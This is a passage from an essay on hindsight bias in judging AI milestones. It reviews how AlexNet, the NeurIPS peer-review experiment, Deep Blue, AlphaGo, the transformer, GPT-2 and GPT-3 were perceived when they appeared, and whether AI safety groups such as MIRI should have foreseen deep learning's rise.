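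The researchers also trained a machine-learning model that took account of the cables' subjects. It flagged 200 cables from 1979, including 27 that historians had selected. Another 83 were reasonable choices, since they dealt with the same subjects as the 27 and historians had no need to print every cable about one negotiation. But the model missed 141 cables that historians did select. Among the selected cables, one of the lowest scores went to an unclassified message about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. A fair account of AI would also have to include results like this, which mattered later but gave people little reason to notice them at the time.

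AI researchers have tested their own judgement at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where AlexNet was presented in 2012. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, that share would have been about 23.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Because the sample was small, the true share could be below 40% or above 60%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when later chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, about half of the accepted papers would again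 have changed with a different committee.

Reviewers can disagree and still be good judges on average, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had practically no correlation with citations (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Their answers about whether each paper might have a major impact did slightly better, at 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). The best predictor was how confident reviewers felt about their own reviews, at 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts readers.

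Quality scores predicted citations better for the rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of these and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Even so, the most-cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

These figures may slightly understate the reviewers' ability. Accepted papers had mostly scored well, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Citations are also a rough measure of importance, and the quality score was not meant to predict them. AlexNet was easier to judge in one respect, because anyone who followed the ImageNet contest could compare every team's score, while a reviewer handled at most five papers. Still, the experiment suggests that experts at the time could have found something like the 40 in the illustration, with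 some bad misses, but would have struggled to pick out the 2.

### Building a fairer list

A historian can remove much of the selection by deciding what counts as a milestone before she looks at what happened next. The simplest way is to apply a fixed rule to every result from a period. Epoch AI's *Overview*, for instance, defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) when they came out. A historian can apply that rule without knowing what became of the models. But the outcome can still influence the choice of rule. People in 2026 care about training compute largely because they know that using more of it worked. Someone in 2012 might instead have ranked results by how hard the task is for people, which would have put a program that wins quiz shows well above one that labels photographs.

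A historian could also choose milestones by looking for sudden breaks from a measured trend. For AlexNet, she could make a rough calculation from the ImageNet scores. This method works only where researchers had tested the same ability for several years, so it misses new abilities. She also has to say how many trends she looked at. If ordinary variation produces an apparent jump on each benchmark one year in 20, she should expect about five meaningless jumps a year across 100 benchmarks.

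Prizes, headlines and year-end lists from the same year as a milestone are good evidence of what people noticed, but a poor guide to technical importance, because they favour impressive public demonstrations. IBM, for example, had a television audience and an advertising budget that three researchers in Toronto lacked.

The best evidence is a judgement written down before the outcome, as the NeurIPS experiment shows. Shortly before the 2014 results came out, Cortes forecast that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, Lawrence forecast 20%, and the median answer on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The true figure was about 26%. The results still surprised some researchers, who mostly discussed the same finding in another form, that half of the accepted papers would have changed. A historian with only their reactions might conclude that nobody had predicted the result. However,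 written forecasts about particular AI results are much rarer than opinions formed afterwards, and forecasters may not be typical of their field.

Combining these methods is probably the best way to test the charge that AI safety ignored a milestone. The historian could take candidate milestones from the contests, prizes and reviews of the period, use written judgements to see which ones stood out, and only then look up what became of them.

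### Why some selection is unavoidable

A historian might object that nobody wants to read a history of AI that gives 38 dead ends as much space as the 2 turning points. The philosopher Arthur Danto had a deeper version of this objection, which Risi and colleagues set out to test with the cables. Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. Even this chronicler couldn't tell which events future historians would find significant, because the historians' judgement depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. The chronicler would have had to foresee the French Revolution and how it changed people's ideas of sovereignty to grasp the full importance of the storming of the Bastille in 1789. On this view, nobody can identify a historic event without using the outcome.

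The objection is sound for a history of what happened. Someone explaining how deep learning took over machine learning should start with AlexNet or something like it, and can leave Watson out. But it is a mistake to use that list of milestones to judge people who didn't have it. Danto's argument counts in their favour, because nobody can blame them for not knowing what even the ideal chronicler couldn't know.

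This doesn't clear AI safety organisations completely, though, because people do recognise some events as historic at once. Parisians saw the fall of the Bastille as a legitimate popular revolution within days, and the moon landing and the discovery of the structure of DNA seemed historic immediately and still do. The organisations also had an easier task than Danto's chronicler. They only needed to know whether AlexNet made dangerous AI more likely, or likely sooner, than they had thought, not what its place in history would be. A historian asking whether they should have seen that much can still study AlexNet, provided she compares it with the other results competing for their attention in 2012.

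## How AlexNet looked in 2012 and 2013

Records from 2012 and 2013 should come first, because hindsight may have shaped later accounts of AlexNet, which are more vivid and more certain than most of what people wrote at the time.

### The result

In the ImageNet contest, a program could offer five labels for each photograph. Its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none was right. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported an error of 15.3% for AlexNet, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. Some sources, such as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), give AlexNet's error as 16.4%.

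Both figures are correct, because the Toronto team tried more than one version. A single network got 18.2% of the photographs wrong. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks cut the error to 16.4%. The team also trained two networks on the whole ImageNet collection, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, before adjusting them to the contest's 1,000 categories. Averaging the predictions of these two and the earlier five gave 15.3%. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, list 16.4% as the team's result and mention 15.3% in a note as the score with extra training data.

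The 16.4% figure is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on images from outside the contest. By that figure, AlexNet still beat the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points, while the second, third and fourth teams were within one point of each other (26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%). Even a single network would have won by eight points, although the Tokyo team had averaged several programs. Anyone who saw the results would have noticed how far ahead AlexNet was.

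### What people wrote at the time

AlexNet's inventors wrote in 2012 that all their experiments suggested they would get better results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. They had trained the network for five or six days on two graphics chips, a type of chip developed for video games, and memory was one of the main limits on the network's size. But they also wrote that they still had many orders of magnitude to go before matching the brain pathway that people use to recognise objects.

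Hinton was bolder in public. "There's no looking back now," he told the New York Times that November, explaining that the method would improve as people made it bigger and faster. The article, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), also quoted Yann LeCun of New York University, who had developed the type of network to which AlexNet belongs. He called the recent jump in accuracy "very rare indeed". In the title of a talk at MIT in August 2011, LeCun had predicted that within five years everyone would let computers learn which visual features to look for, instead of designing the features by hand. He later said that the speed of the change had still surprised him.

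These statements are strong evidence against the claim that nobody could have known. Within two months of the contest, two leading experts said in a major newspaper that something unusual was happening, and one said it would continue. But readers had some reason for caution, because both men had spent decades on neural networks, and Markoff warned that AI researchers had been badly overoptimistic in the 1960s and again in the 1980s.

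Other well-informed people were much gloomier. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published the blog post *The state of Computer Vision and AI* on 22 October 2012, nine days after the end of the Florence conference where the Toronto team presented its result. Karpathy (2012) discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while President Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. To get the joke, a computer would have to know how scales work, realise that the man can't see the foot, and guess that he is about to be confused by his weight. Karpathy listed ImageNet among the tests researchers used for their best methods, and called the state of computer vision and AI "pathetic" compared with the task ahead. He doubted that a lot more data and a few more tricks would be enough.

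Karpathy's post shows that someone close to the subject could survey the field in the month of AlexNet's win and conclude that AI was a very long way off. He didn't mention AlexNet, so the post isn't evidence that he had considered the result and dismissed it. He and Hinton also disagreed less than it might seem. A safety researcher who read both in late 2012 could reasonably have believed Hinton's claim that the method would keep improving and Karpathy's claim that labeling a photograph was a small part of understanding it.

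The psychologist Gary Marcus took a similar view in the New Yorker that November. *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012) described deep learning as only part of what building intelligent machines would require. Marcus argued that it had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. This objection was especially relevant to AI safety, because the field's arguments at the time concerned agents that choose actions to reach a goal, and a program that can't represent causes is not an obvious candidate for such an agent.

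### What people remembered later

Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley vision researcher who was in the audience, wrote one of the most detailed accounts of the Florence workshop. He wrote it in 2017, after deep learning had taken over his field, to introduce a reprint of the AlexNet paper. He recalled that everyone was impressed but people debated how general the result was. They asked whether success at labelling whole photographs would extend to harder tasks such as object detection, and whether other groups could reproduce the result or would find it fragile.

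They also asked whether they could trust the training method, stochastic gradient descent. It runs the network on a small batch of examples, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. It can get stuck at a point where no small change helps, even though a very different set of weights would do much better. Nobody could guarantee that it would end with a good set of weights.

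*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) confirms part of Malik's account. It says that people at the workshop "vigorously debated" the significance of the result, and that the central issue was whether it would carry over to object detection. Malik co-wrote the paper, so this is not independent confirmation, but it dates from only about a year after the workshop. The other two doubts rest on what he remembered in 2017. He describes the sceptics as scientists who went back to their laboratories to find out whether their doubts were justified. That may be accurate, but Malik had been a sceptic himself and had reason to remember them favourably.

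Other recollections make the workshop sound more decisive. Understanding AI, drawing on a later book by the journalist Cade Metz, describes LeCun standing up after the talk to call AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". LeCun's comment to Markoff in November 2012 was enthusiastic but milder. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, remembered that she at first disbelieved the result, because most people in her field thought neural networks were obsolete.

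Karpathy is the most useful witness because he wrote about the period twice. In *Feature Learning Escapades*, Karpathy (2014) described AlexNet as the paper that changed the course of computer vision, and said that neither he nor, he thought, most of the community had expected "such an astronomical leap". Less than two years earlier, he had surveyed the field without mentioning AlexNet. His view probably changed as the evidence came in, although he may have recognized the leap in October 2012, as a historian who had only the 2014 post might assume.

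### What settled the doubts

Object detection is harder than labelling a photograph because the program has to find each object and draw a box around it. Girshick and colleagues noted that progress on the standard test, PASCAL VOC, had been slow between 2010 and 2012. Their system, R-CNN, picked out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, ran each region through a network of AlexNet's design, and then scored the result with a separate classifier for each type of object. Few photographs came with boxes to learn from, so the team first trained the network on ImageNet's labels and then adjusted it using the smaller set with boxes. The adjustment added eight points to R-CNN's test score.

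Girshick and colleagues first posted the paper in November 2013. In a 2014 revision, they reported that R-CNN scored 50.2% on the 2010 edition of the test, and 53.7% with an extra step to correct the boxes' positions. The score rises when a program finds objects and falls when it raises false alarms. An earlier system that selected regions the same way had scored 35.1%. Because both systems started from the same regions, most of the gain must have come from the network. This answered the question about detection just over a year after the workshop.

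Other groups had also reproduced AlexNet and improved on it by then, which showed that the result was robust. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University, reports that they rebuilt the network to its original design and came within 0.1% of the published error. They then found better designs, and showed that the network could handle other collections of images after they retrained only its last layer. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, at least eight teams beat AlexNet's 16.4%, and the winning entry, from Zeiler's company Clarifai, had an error of 11.7%.

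No theory resolved the doubt about training. Malik acknowledged in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof that the method was robust, but by then students and companies had made it work in many settings. Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledged that there was "no clear understanding of why [convolutional networks] perform so well".

By the end of 2013, vision researchers who had been cautious in October 2012 had good answers to two of their three questions, and they had a practical answer to the third soon after. Their caution looks reasonable, and it delayed them by about a year. But all three questions were about computer vision, so the answers did not show whether neural networks could plan or reason, which Marcus had questioned.

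### How big the jump was

AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, tried to measure how far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the lowest error rate from each contest, which was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. These figures match the organisers' table.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the error falls by the same number of points each year. The best error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, a fall of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet arrived about three years early.

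A steady fall in the error rate is not very realistic, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, where each halving counts as equal progress, and with the reciprocal (one divided by the error), where improvements at low error rates count for even more.

| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Jump, after subtracting one year |
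|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | About 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | About 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error (in per cent) | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | About 6 years |

The jump is less than ten years of earlier progress, the size that AI Impacts was looking for, on all of these scales. This is weak evidence that AlexNet was less of a surprise than people say, because the "trend" is just the difference between two contests, and AI Impacts says that its shape is entirely ambiguous. A small change in the 2011 winner's score could have pushed the jump past ten years. On the reciprocal scale, the jump would have been about 12 years if the winner had done one point worse, with an error of 26.8%, and about three years if it had done one point better.

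The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a single network on the original 2010 photographs, and its error was 17.0%. The previous best had been 28.2% in the 2010 contest and 25.7% in work published since. If the 25.7% result came a year after the contest, the same three calculations give jumps of roughly two and a half, three and a half and five years, so the changes in the test can't explain the jump.

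The calculation shows how far AlexNet stood out from the other entries in its contest. It can't show that AlexNet stood out from everything else that happened in AI in 2012, since AI Impacts measured only one trend here. It also can't show that the trend was important. A program could have jumped several years ahead in recognising traffic signs without giving anyone reason to worry.

An observer in 2012 also couldn't tell whether AlexNet was a single leap or the start of faster progress. The contest's lowest error rate fell by another 4.7 percentage points in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, about twice as fast as before AlexNet. By late 2014, an observer could see from the contest results that the pace had changed.

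### Who reacted

Vision laboratories reacted first. Slides from a July lecture by LeCun (2013) date the era of hand-designed features in object recognition to "2006 - 2012". LeCun had an obvious interest in declaring it over, but by 2014 almost all of the 36 teams in the contest used networks of AlexNet's type.

Within months of the contest, Google also bought the three inventors' company for $44 million. The company had been set up only to be bought, according to Understanding AI. When Karpathy was an intern at Google in 2011, the small team there was thinking carefully about how networks might learn from unlabelled video. When he returned as an intern in 2013, he found engineers applying large networks like AlexNet to every problem they could find. Even AlexNet's inventors, who were right about neural networks, had wrongly expected that learning from unlabelled images first would help.

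The press covered deep learning but barely mentioned AlexNet. Markoff never mentioned the ImageNet contest in his front-page article. His main example was a contest sponsored by the drug company Merck, in which Hinton's students predicted which molecules might make effective drugs. He also described a Swiss program that beat people at recognising traffic signs, a Google network running on 16,000 computers, and a Microsoft demonstration in China that turned a speaker's English into spoken Mandarin. The dangers he raised were robots taking people's jobs and cheaper surveillance.

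A historian who searches the newspapers of 2012 for "AlexNet" will find almost nothing, partly because other people started using that name later. The Toronto team had entered the contest as SuperVision. A search for "deep learning" is fairer, and deep learning was front-page news. The story also reached computer scientists outside the field. Within a week, Steed (2012) passed it on in *Recent Developments in Deep Learning*, on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research.

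Newspaper readers also saw plenty of other AI news. In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, Marcus (2014) complained that the Times kept suggesting that true AI was just around the corner. His examples included its front-page story on deep learning, an article about IBM's Watson working as a chef, and another front-page story about "brainlike" computer chips. Times readers had no easy way to tell that deep learning would matter far more than Watson's cooking.

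By 2014, specialists had less excuse for uncertainty about AlexNet's importance. *Helping robots see the big picture*, an article in Science that year, quotes LeCun as saying that the contest win "changed everything", and reports that billions of dollars had since gone into deep learning research. An organisation that followed AI professionally would almost certainly have known this.

### What AI safety writers said

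There is much less evidence from the time for AI safety than for computer vision. Many people in AI safety wrote on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Within a year of the contest, at least one commenter there called the "smashing victory" of Hinton's team the recent defining moment in computer vision and recommended Hinton's major papers to everyone interested in machine learning.

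The news did reach a forum that AI safety people read, which counts against the idea that they had no chance to hear of it. But one comment can't show what MIRI's staff or its funders thought, and the commenter praised the work as good research and didn't warn about where it might lead.

People have since argued about whether the field bet against deep learning. In one LessWrong exchange from the 2020s, a critic said that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost heavily. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf agreed in two respects. Before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be important, and had expected other methods to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI also thought that deep learning in its current form could not produce an AI with reliably safe goals, so it had looked for approaches that could, expecting to fail but judging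 the attempt worthwhile.

The two sides disagree less than the word "bet" suggests. In a related discussion, a critic accepted that MIRI had chosen research meant to apply to any route to advanced AI, and thought it reasonable for at least one team to prepare in case neural networks disappointed. But the critic thought MIRI had missed an opportunity by not putting more effort into studying neural networks. The critic also thought Yudkowsky was plainly sceptical of them, even though he had been cautious since 2008 about making predictions that events could disprove.

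Another critic argued that deep learning had caught LessWrong by surprise, and that MIRI's leaders seemed to have assumed that simply adding data and computing power couldn't work. A respondent pointed out that there was no AlexNet to learn from before 2012. The respondent thought that well-informed people should have considered machine learning with a lot of computing power a plausible path to advanced AI, but that it was unclear whether what they knew in 2010 justified giving it a high probability.

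All of these people already knew how things had turned out. The admission about Yudkowsky's expectations is fairly credible, since it came from his own side. But it concerns the years before deep learning took off, and failing to predict a result is different from ignoring it afterward. MIRI's other explanation is harder to judge. If its researchers considered neural networks in 2013 and decided to work on something else, they discounted AlexNet rather than failing to notice it. If they came up with this explanation only later, they may still have ignored AlexNet.

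MIRI's research plans, newsletters and correspondence from 2013 and 2014 would be better evidence than anything either side wrote in the 2020s. A 2013 plan that gave reasons for not working on neural networks would support MIRI's defenders, while two years of plans that never mentioned them would support its critics.

### What people could have known, and when

By late 2012, anyone who followed the ImageNet contest knew that a neural network was much better than its rivals at labelling photographs. It was still reasonable to doubt that neural networks would take over computer vision, but a year later it no longer was. Whether this was a step towards AI that could do serious harm was a further judgement, and the vision results did not settle it in either year. Still, Hinton's remark that the method would improve with size was a good reason to keep watching, and by late 2014 two more years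 of results supported it.

| Date | What an attentive outsider could know | What was still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | AlexNet's error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks had also done well with speech, traffic signs and drug molecules. Hinton expected larger networks to do better. | Whether the result would extend to object detection, whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether the training method was reliable. Karpathy and Marcus thought that understanding and reasoning were far off. |
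| Late 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus had reproduced AlexNet, and the best error was down to 11.7%. R-CNN had carried the method over to object detection. Google had bought the Toronto team's company. | Why the networks worked so well, and whether they could do more than recognise patterns. |
| Late 2014 | The best error was 6.7%, close to the 5% or so of a trained person. Almost every team in the contest used the method, and billions of dollars had gone into deep learning. | Whether the method could lead to planning, reasoning or general intelligence, and how soon. |

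## How AlphaGo, GPT-2, GPT-3 and a 2026 milestone looked on arrival

People who saw AlexNet's result in 2012 agreed that it labelled photographs very well but disagreed about how far the method would go. If informed people disagreed in the same way about most striking AI results, their hesitation over AlexNet was ordinary. The reactions to six other results, from 1997 to 2026, are some evidence of whether they did. The sample favours results that proved influential, because the transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are famous largely for what came after them. Including Deep Blue, whose methods spread little beyond games, and Claude Mythos Preview, whose consequences nobody knows yet, partly offsets this bias.

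### Two programs that beat champions

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. A year earlier the computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students that such a win was many years away. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake but didn't think general AI was any closer. He wrote that Deep Blue could win at chess but couldn't recognise a chess piece or pick one up. He saw no big breakthroughs coming soon, and described neural networks as one tool among several that worked some of the time.

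His remark about neural networks was a fair description in 1997, though today it is easy to read as a missed warning. His main point, that Deep Blue was extremely narrow, has held up.

Experts also disagreed about what had made Deep Blue so strong. IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use AI. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) replied that searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions was one of AI's oldest techniques. He thought IBM avoided the term because AI had a bad name, partly because AI researchers had been promising a champion chess program within ten years almost continuously since about 1960.

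*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gave two opposite explanations for Deep Blue's win. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, while Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, and Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. Deep Blue was twice as fast as the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996, but looking one move further ahead multiplied the positions to examine by four or five. Doubling the speed therefore let it look at most half a move further ahead, too little to explain how much better it played. Simon and Munakata concluded that future programs should learn patterns for themselves, and listed neural networks as one of four ways to do it. This was good advice, but readers could not tell from it which of the four would work.

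Seirawan had expected Kasparov to win easily and was stunned when he didn't. In the same article, he called a human defeat inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007. The two statements are compatible, since he may have been surprised only by the date, but anyone who read only the second would think he had expected Kasparov to lose.

DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced in January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Go has too many possible moves at each turn for Deep Blue's kind of search. DeepMind trained one neural network on about 29 million positions from human games to suggest good moves, improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo searched ahead only along promising moves.

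Hardly anyone who knew computer Go doubted the size of AlphaGo's improvement. Less than two years earlier, a press article on Go programs had warned that even ten more years might be too optimistic. Simon Lucas wrote on a mailing list for Go programmers, in a thread titled *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), that he was struggling to think of another mature, strongly contested AI challenge where a new system had improved so much.

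Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016) disagreed about what AlphaGo meant for general AI. One called it a big deal for Go but not for general AI. Go has fixed rules, no luck and no hidden information, and the program mostly combined known techniques on a very large scale. Another commenter took it as a further sign that general AI was near. This commenter disputed the common objection that neural networks need far more data than humans do, estimating that a top professional takes in between 100,000 and a million games in a career, while AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 human games. Others thought the estimate for professionals was too high, and AlphaGo had also played about a million games against itself.

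Much of the argument was about where AlphaGo's skill came from. If it came mainly from human games, the method would work only where experts had left large records, but if it came from self-play, the method might work for any task a computer could simulate and score. Commenters read the same technical paper and disagreed. DeepMind settled the question for Go in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but that didn't help with tasks that are hard to simulate.

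A sceptic on LessWrong objected that people could have made the same case for alarm when computers mastered draughts or chess. Yudkowsky had not counted Deep Blue as a warning sign, and his answer was that AlphaGo's method impressed him more than its victory. A third commenter considered AlphaGo no more and no less of a sign than AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet win, so at least one reader was already using that win as a yardstick by early 2016.

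General readers had a similar argument. *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), presented games as a way to develop flexible algorithms and listed the earlier ones that computers had mastered, starting with noughts and crosses in 1952. In the MetaFilter thread *Tic-Tac-Toe, 1952; Checkers, 1994; Chess, 1997; Go, 2016* (2016), one user answered the claim that general AI suddenly looked close with a joke about people posting the same thing in 1986, 1996, 2006 and 2026. The London Review of Books (2016) focused on the one game Lee won, with a move that fascinated people interested in what separates human from artificial intelligence.

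In a LessWrong exchange about forecasting, one person argued that outsiders who extend a trend can beat experts who are absorbed in current difficulties. Another replied that most such forecasts fail, and that it is easy to pick the successful ones in retrospect. This is a good objection to anyone who now draws a trend line from AlexNet through AlphaGo to GPT-3 and says it was visible at the time. The objection would be much weaker against someone who drew the line in 2016 and recorded a prediction from it.

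### The transformer

The next results to revive the argument came from language models, and relied on a network design that did not exist when AlphaGo won. "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by Google researchers, introduced this design, the transformer, in June 2017. Earlier language networks usually read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer relates all the words to one another at once, so computers can process them in parallel and train much larger networks in the same time.

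The main evidence in "Attention Is All You Need" was that the transformer translated English into German and French better than earlier systems, after less training. The researchers clearly hoped it would be useful beyond translation, since they also tested it on grammatical analysis and said they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. But the translation scores gave no sign that it would lead to a program that could write essays or software.

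Even people who followed the subject closely were slow to single out the transformer. In a later discussion of GPT-2, a transformer, a LessWrong commenter gave about an 80% chance that other designs would match the best language models within three years. A safety researcher who read the 2017 transformer paper and moved on had missed very little that anyone could have pointed to at the time.

### GPT-2 and the doubts about deep learning

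Gary Marcus was sceptical about deep learning in 2012 and had more evidence by the start of 2018. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he argued that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He quoted the Google researcher François Chollet, who thought that deep learning had already reached diminishing returns in vision and speech.

Four of his ten concerns were about learning and language:

- Deep learning needed thousands or millions of examples. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can use the word at once, but a network had no way to learn from a definition.
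- What a network learned was shallow. A program that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
- Networks treated a sentence as a string of words and had no natural way to represent clauses inside clauses.
- They struggled to draw conclusions that a text didn't state. Even when the answer was in the passage, adding one distracting sentence cut the average accuracy of 16 programs from 75% to 36%.

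OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening in fluent English. OpenAI's *Better language models* reported reasonable results about half the time on familiar topics, and worse ones on technical subjects. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious use. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the text "astoundingly humanlike", but thought headlines about an AI too dangerous to release were overwrought.

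Careful readers found many flaws in GPT-2's writing. Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, examined a sample in which scientists named unicorns after their distinctive horn, but the next sentence said the unicorns had four horns. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find any flaws even when asked to look. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with people who were skimming, but that machine learning generally couldn't do explicit reasoning. The blogger Scott Alexander looked at the same samples and argued that GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence.

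The dispute was about what predicting words requires. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, held that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would understand the text, because it would have to work out the answer to finish a sum or a detective story correctly. Marcus replied in early 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, that prediction is only part of understanding. When he asked GPT-2 how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another, it output five. For four plates with one cookie each, it output 24 cookies. It scored about 20.6% on a small test he had devised. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

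Marcus's examples accurately showed how unreliable GPT-2 was, but they covered only one model. They couldn't show whether a larger model would make the same mistakes, which was what the two sides disagreed about. In the yearly review *2019 News*, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern had already picked scaling (using bigger networks, more data and more computing power) as the theme of 2019.

GPT-2 changed some minds. On a podcast, one host asked his co-host, a former linguist, to say with "no revisionist thinking" whether he would have bet against OpenAI's approach beforehand. The co-host said he would have, and that when he was a student in the 1980s, linguists at MIT thought machine translation was lunacy. Few people say so clearly that they were wrong, though he too was relying on memory.

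### GPT-3

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it in much the same way. Users could describe a task or give a few examples, and GPT-3 would often do the task without further training. It could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic.

Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the GPT-3 announcement seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace", drawing few reactions that weren't dismissive. Gwern was an enthusiast who thought the critics were badly wrong, and this account covers only the first weeks. The public took more notice in the summer of 2020, once OpenAI let people try the model, and in December NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award. Gwern has also edited the essay since 2020, so some of it was written later.

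GPT-3 was harder to judge from its scores than AlexNet. AlexNet's lead was obvious from one column of error rates, but Gwern found that nothing in the standard language benchmarks would have led anyone to expect GPT-3's range. Part of the reason is that important mistakes can be rare. If a model learns to use the right pronoun for every character in a story, every reader will notice the improvement, but by Gwern's estimate its average prediction improves by less than 0.02 bits per letter. (A bit is the information in one coin toss, and people need about 0.7 bits to predict each letter of English.)

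The trend in prediction error was better evidence. OpenAI researchers had found that language models' errors fell along a smooth curve as the models grew, and GPT-3 stayed on that curve. Gwern had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters and was surprised when they didn't. Nobody had such a regular trend to go on in 2012, when the ImageNet scores covered only two contests. Still, the curve didn't show what a model with a given error would be able to do. Gwern knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions of GPT-3's new abilities or who could say what the next model would learn.

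Gwern's essay also shows how quickly a believer can start to find the past obvious. Looking back over the decade, Gwern called it "unsurprising and easily predicted" for anyone who had paid attention to the right people. But Gwern had been highly sceptical of those people in 2004 and had misjudged GPT-3, and nobody in 2010 had a list of the right people. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, but an editorial note from 2025 says that roughly the race the essay had imagined did follow.

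Others took scaling seriously but had doubts. The LessWrong post *How I’m thinking about GPT-N* mainly gave reasons for scepticism, but called the danger of a large language model guiding a simpler learning program a "super important point". Views were still polarised in July 2021, according to nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*.

Marcus's doubts of 2018 turned out to be mostly wrong as a forecast, since neural networks did not hit a wall where he thought they might. In 2020 he granted that GPT-2 almost always wrote grammatical sentences, although nobody had built any grammar into it, and this undercut his worry about clauses. GPT-3 could pick up a task from instructions, which resolved much of his complaint about definitions. By 2026 a language model could work out long chains of steps for breaking into a computer, which takes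 inference far beyond the reading tests he cited. He was right that such networks need far more data than a person does. Developers have also added other techniques to large neural networks, including training by trial and error, as he recommended, but they have kept those networks as the base.

Calling Marcus's 2018 critique unreasonable would be outcome bias, because the failures he described were real and other researchers had documented them. A safety organisation that read him that January had good grounds to doubt that deep learning alone would reach general AI soon. It had much weaker grounds for ruling that out, and Marcus hadn't ruled it out himself.

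### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Readers today know who won these disputes, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside. Nobody yet has such knowledge about Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

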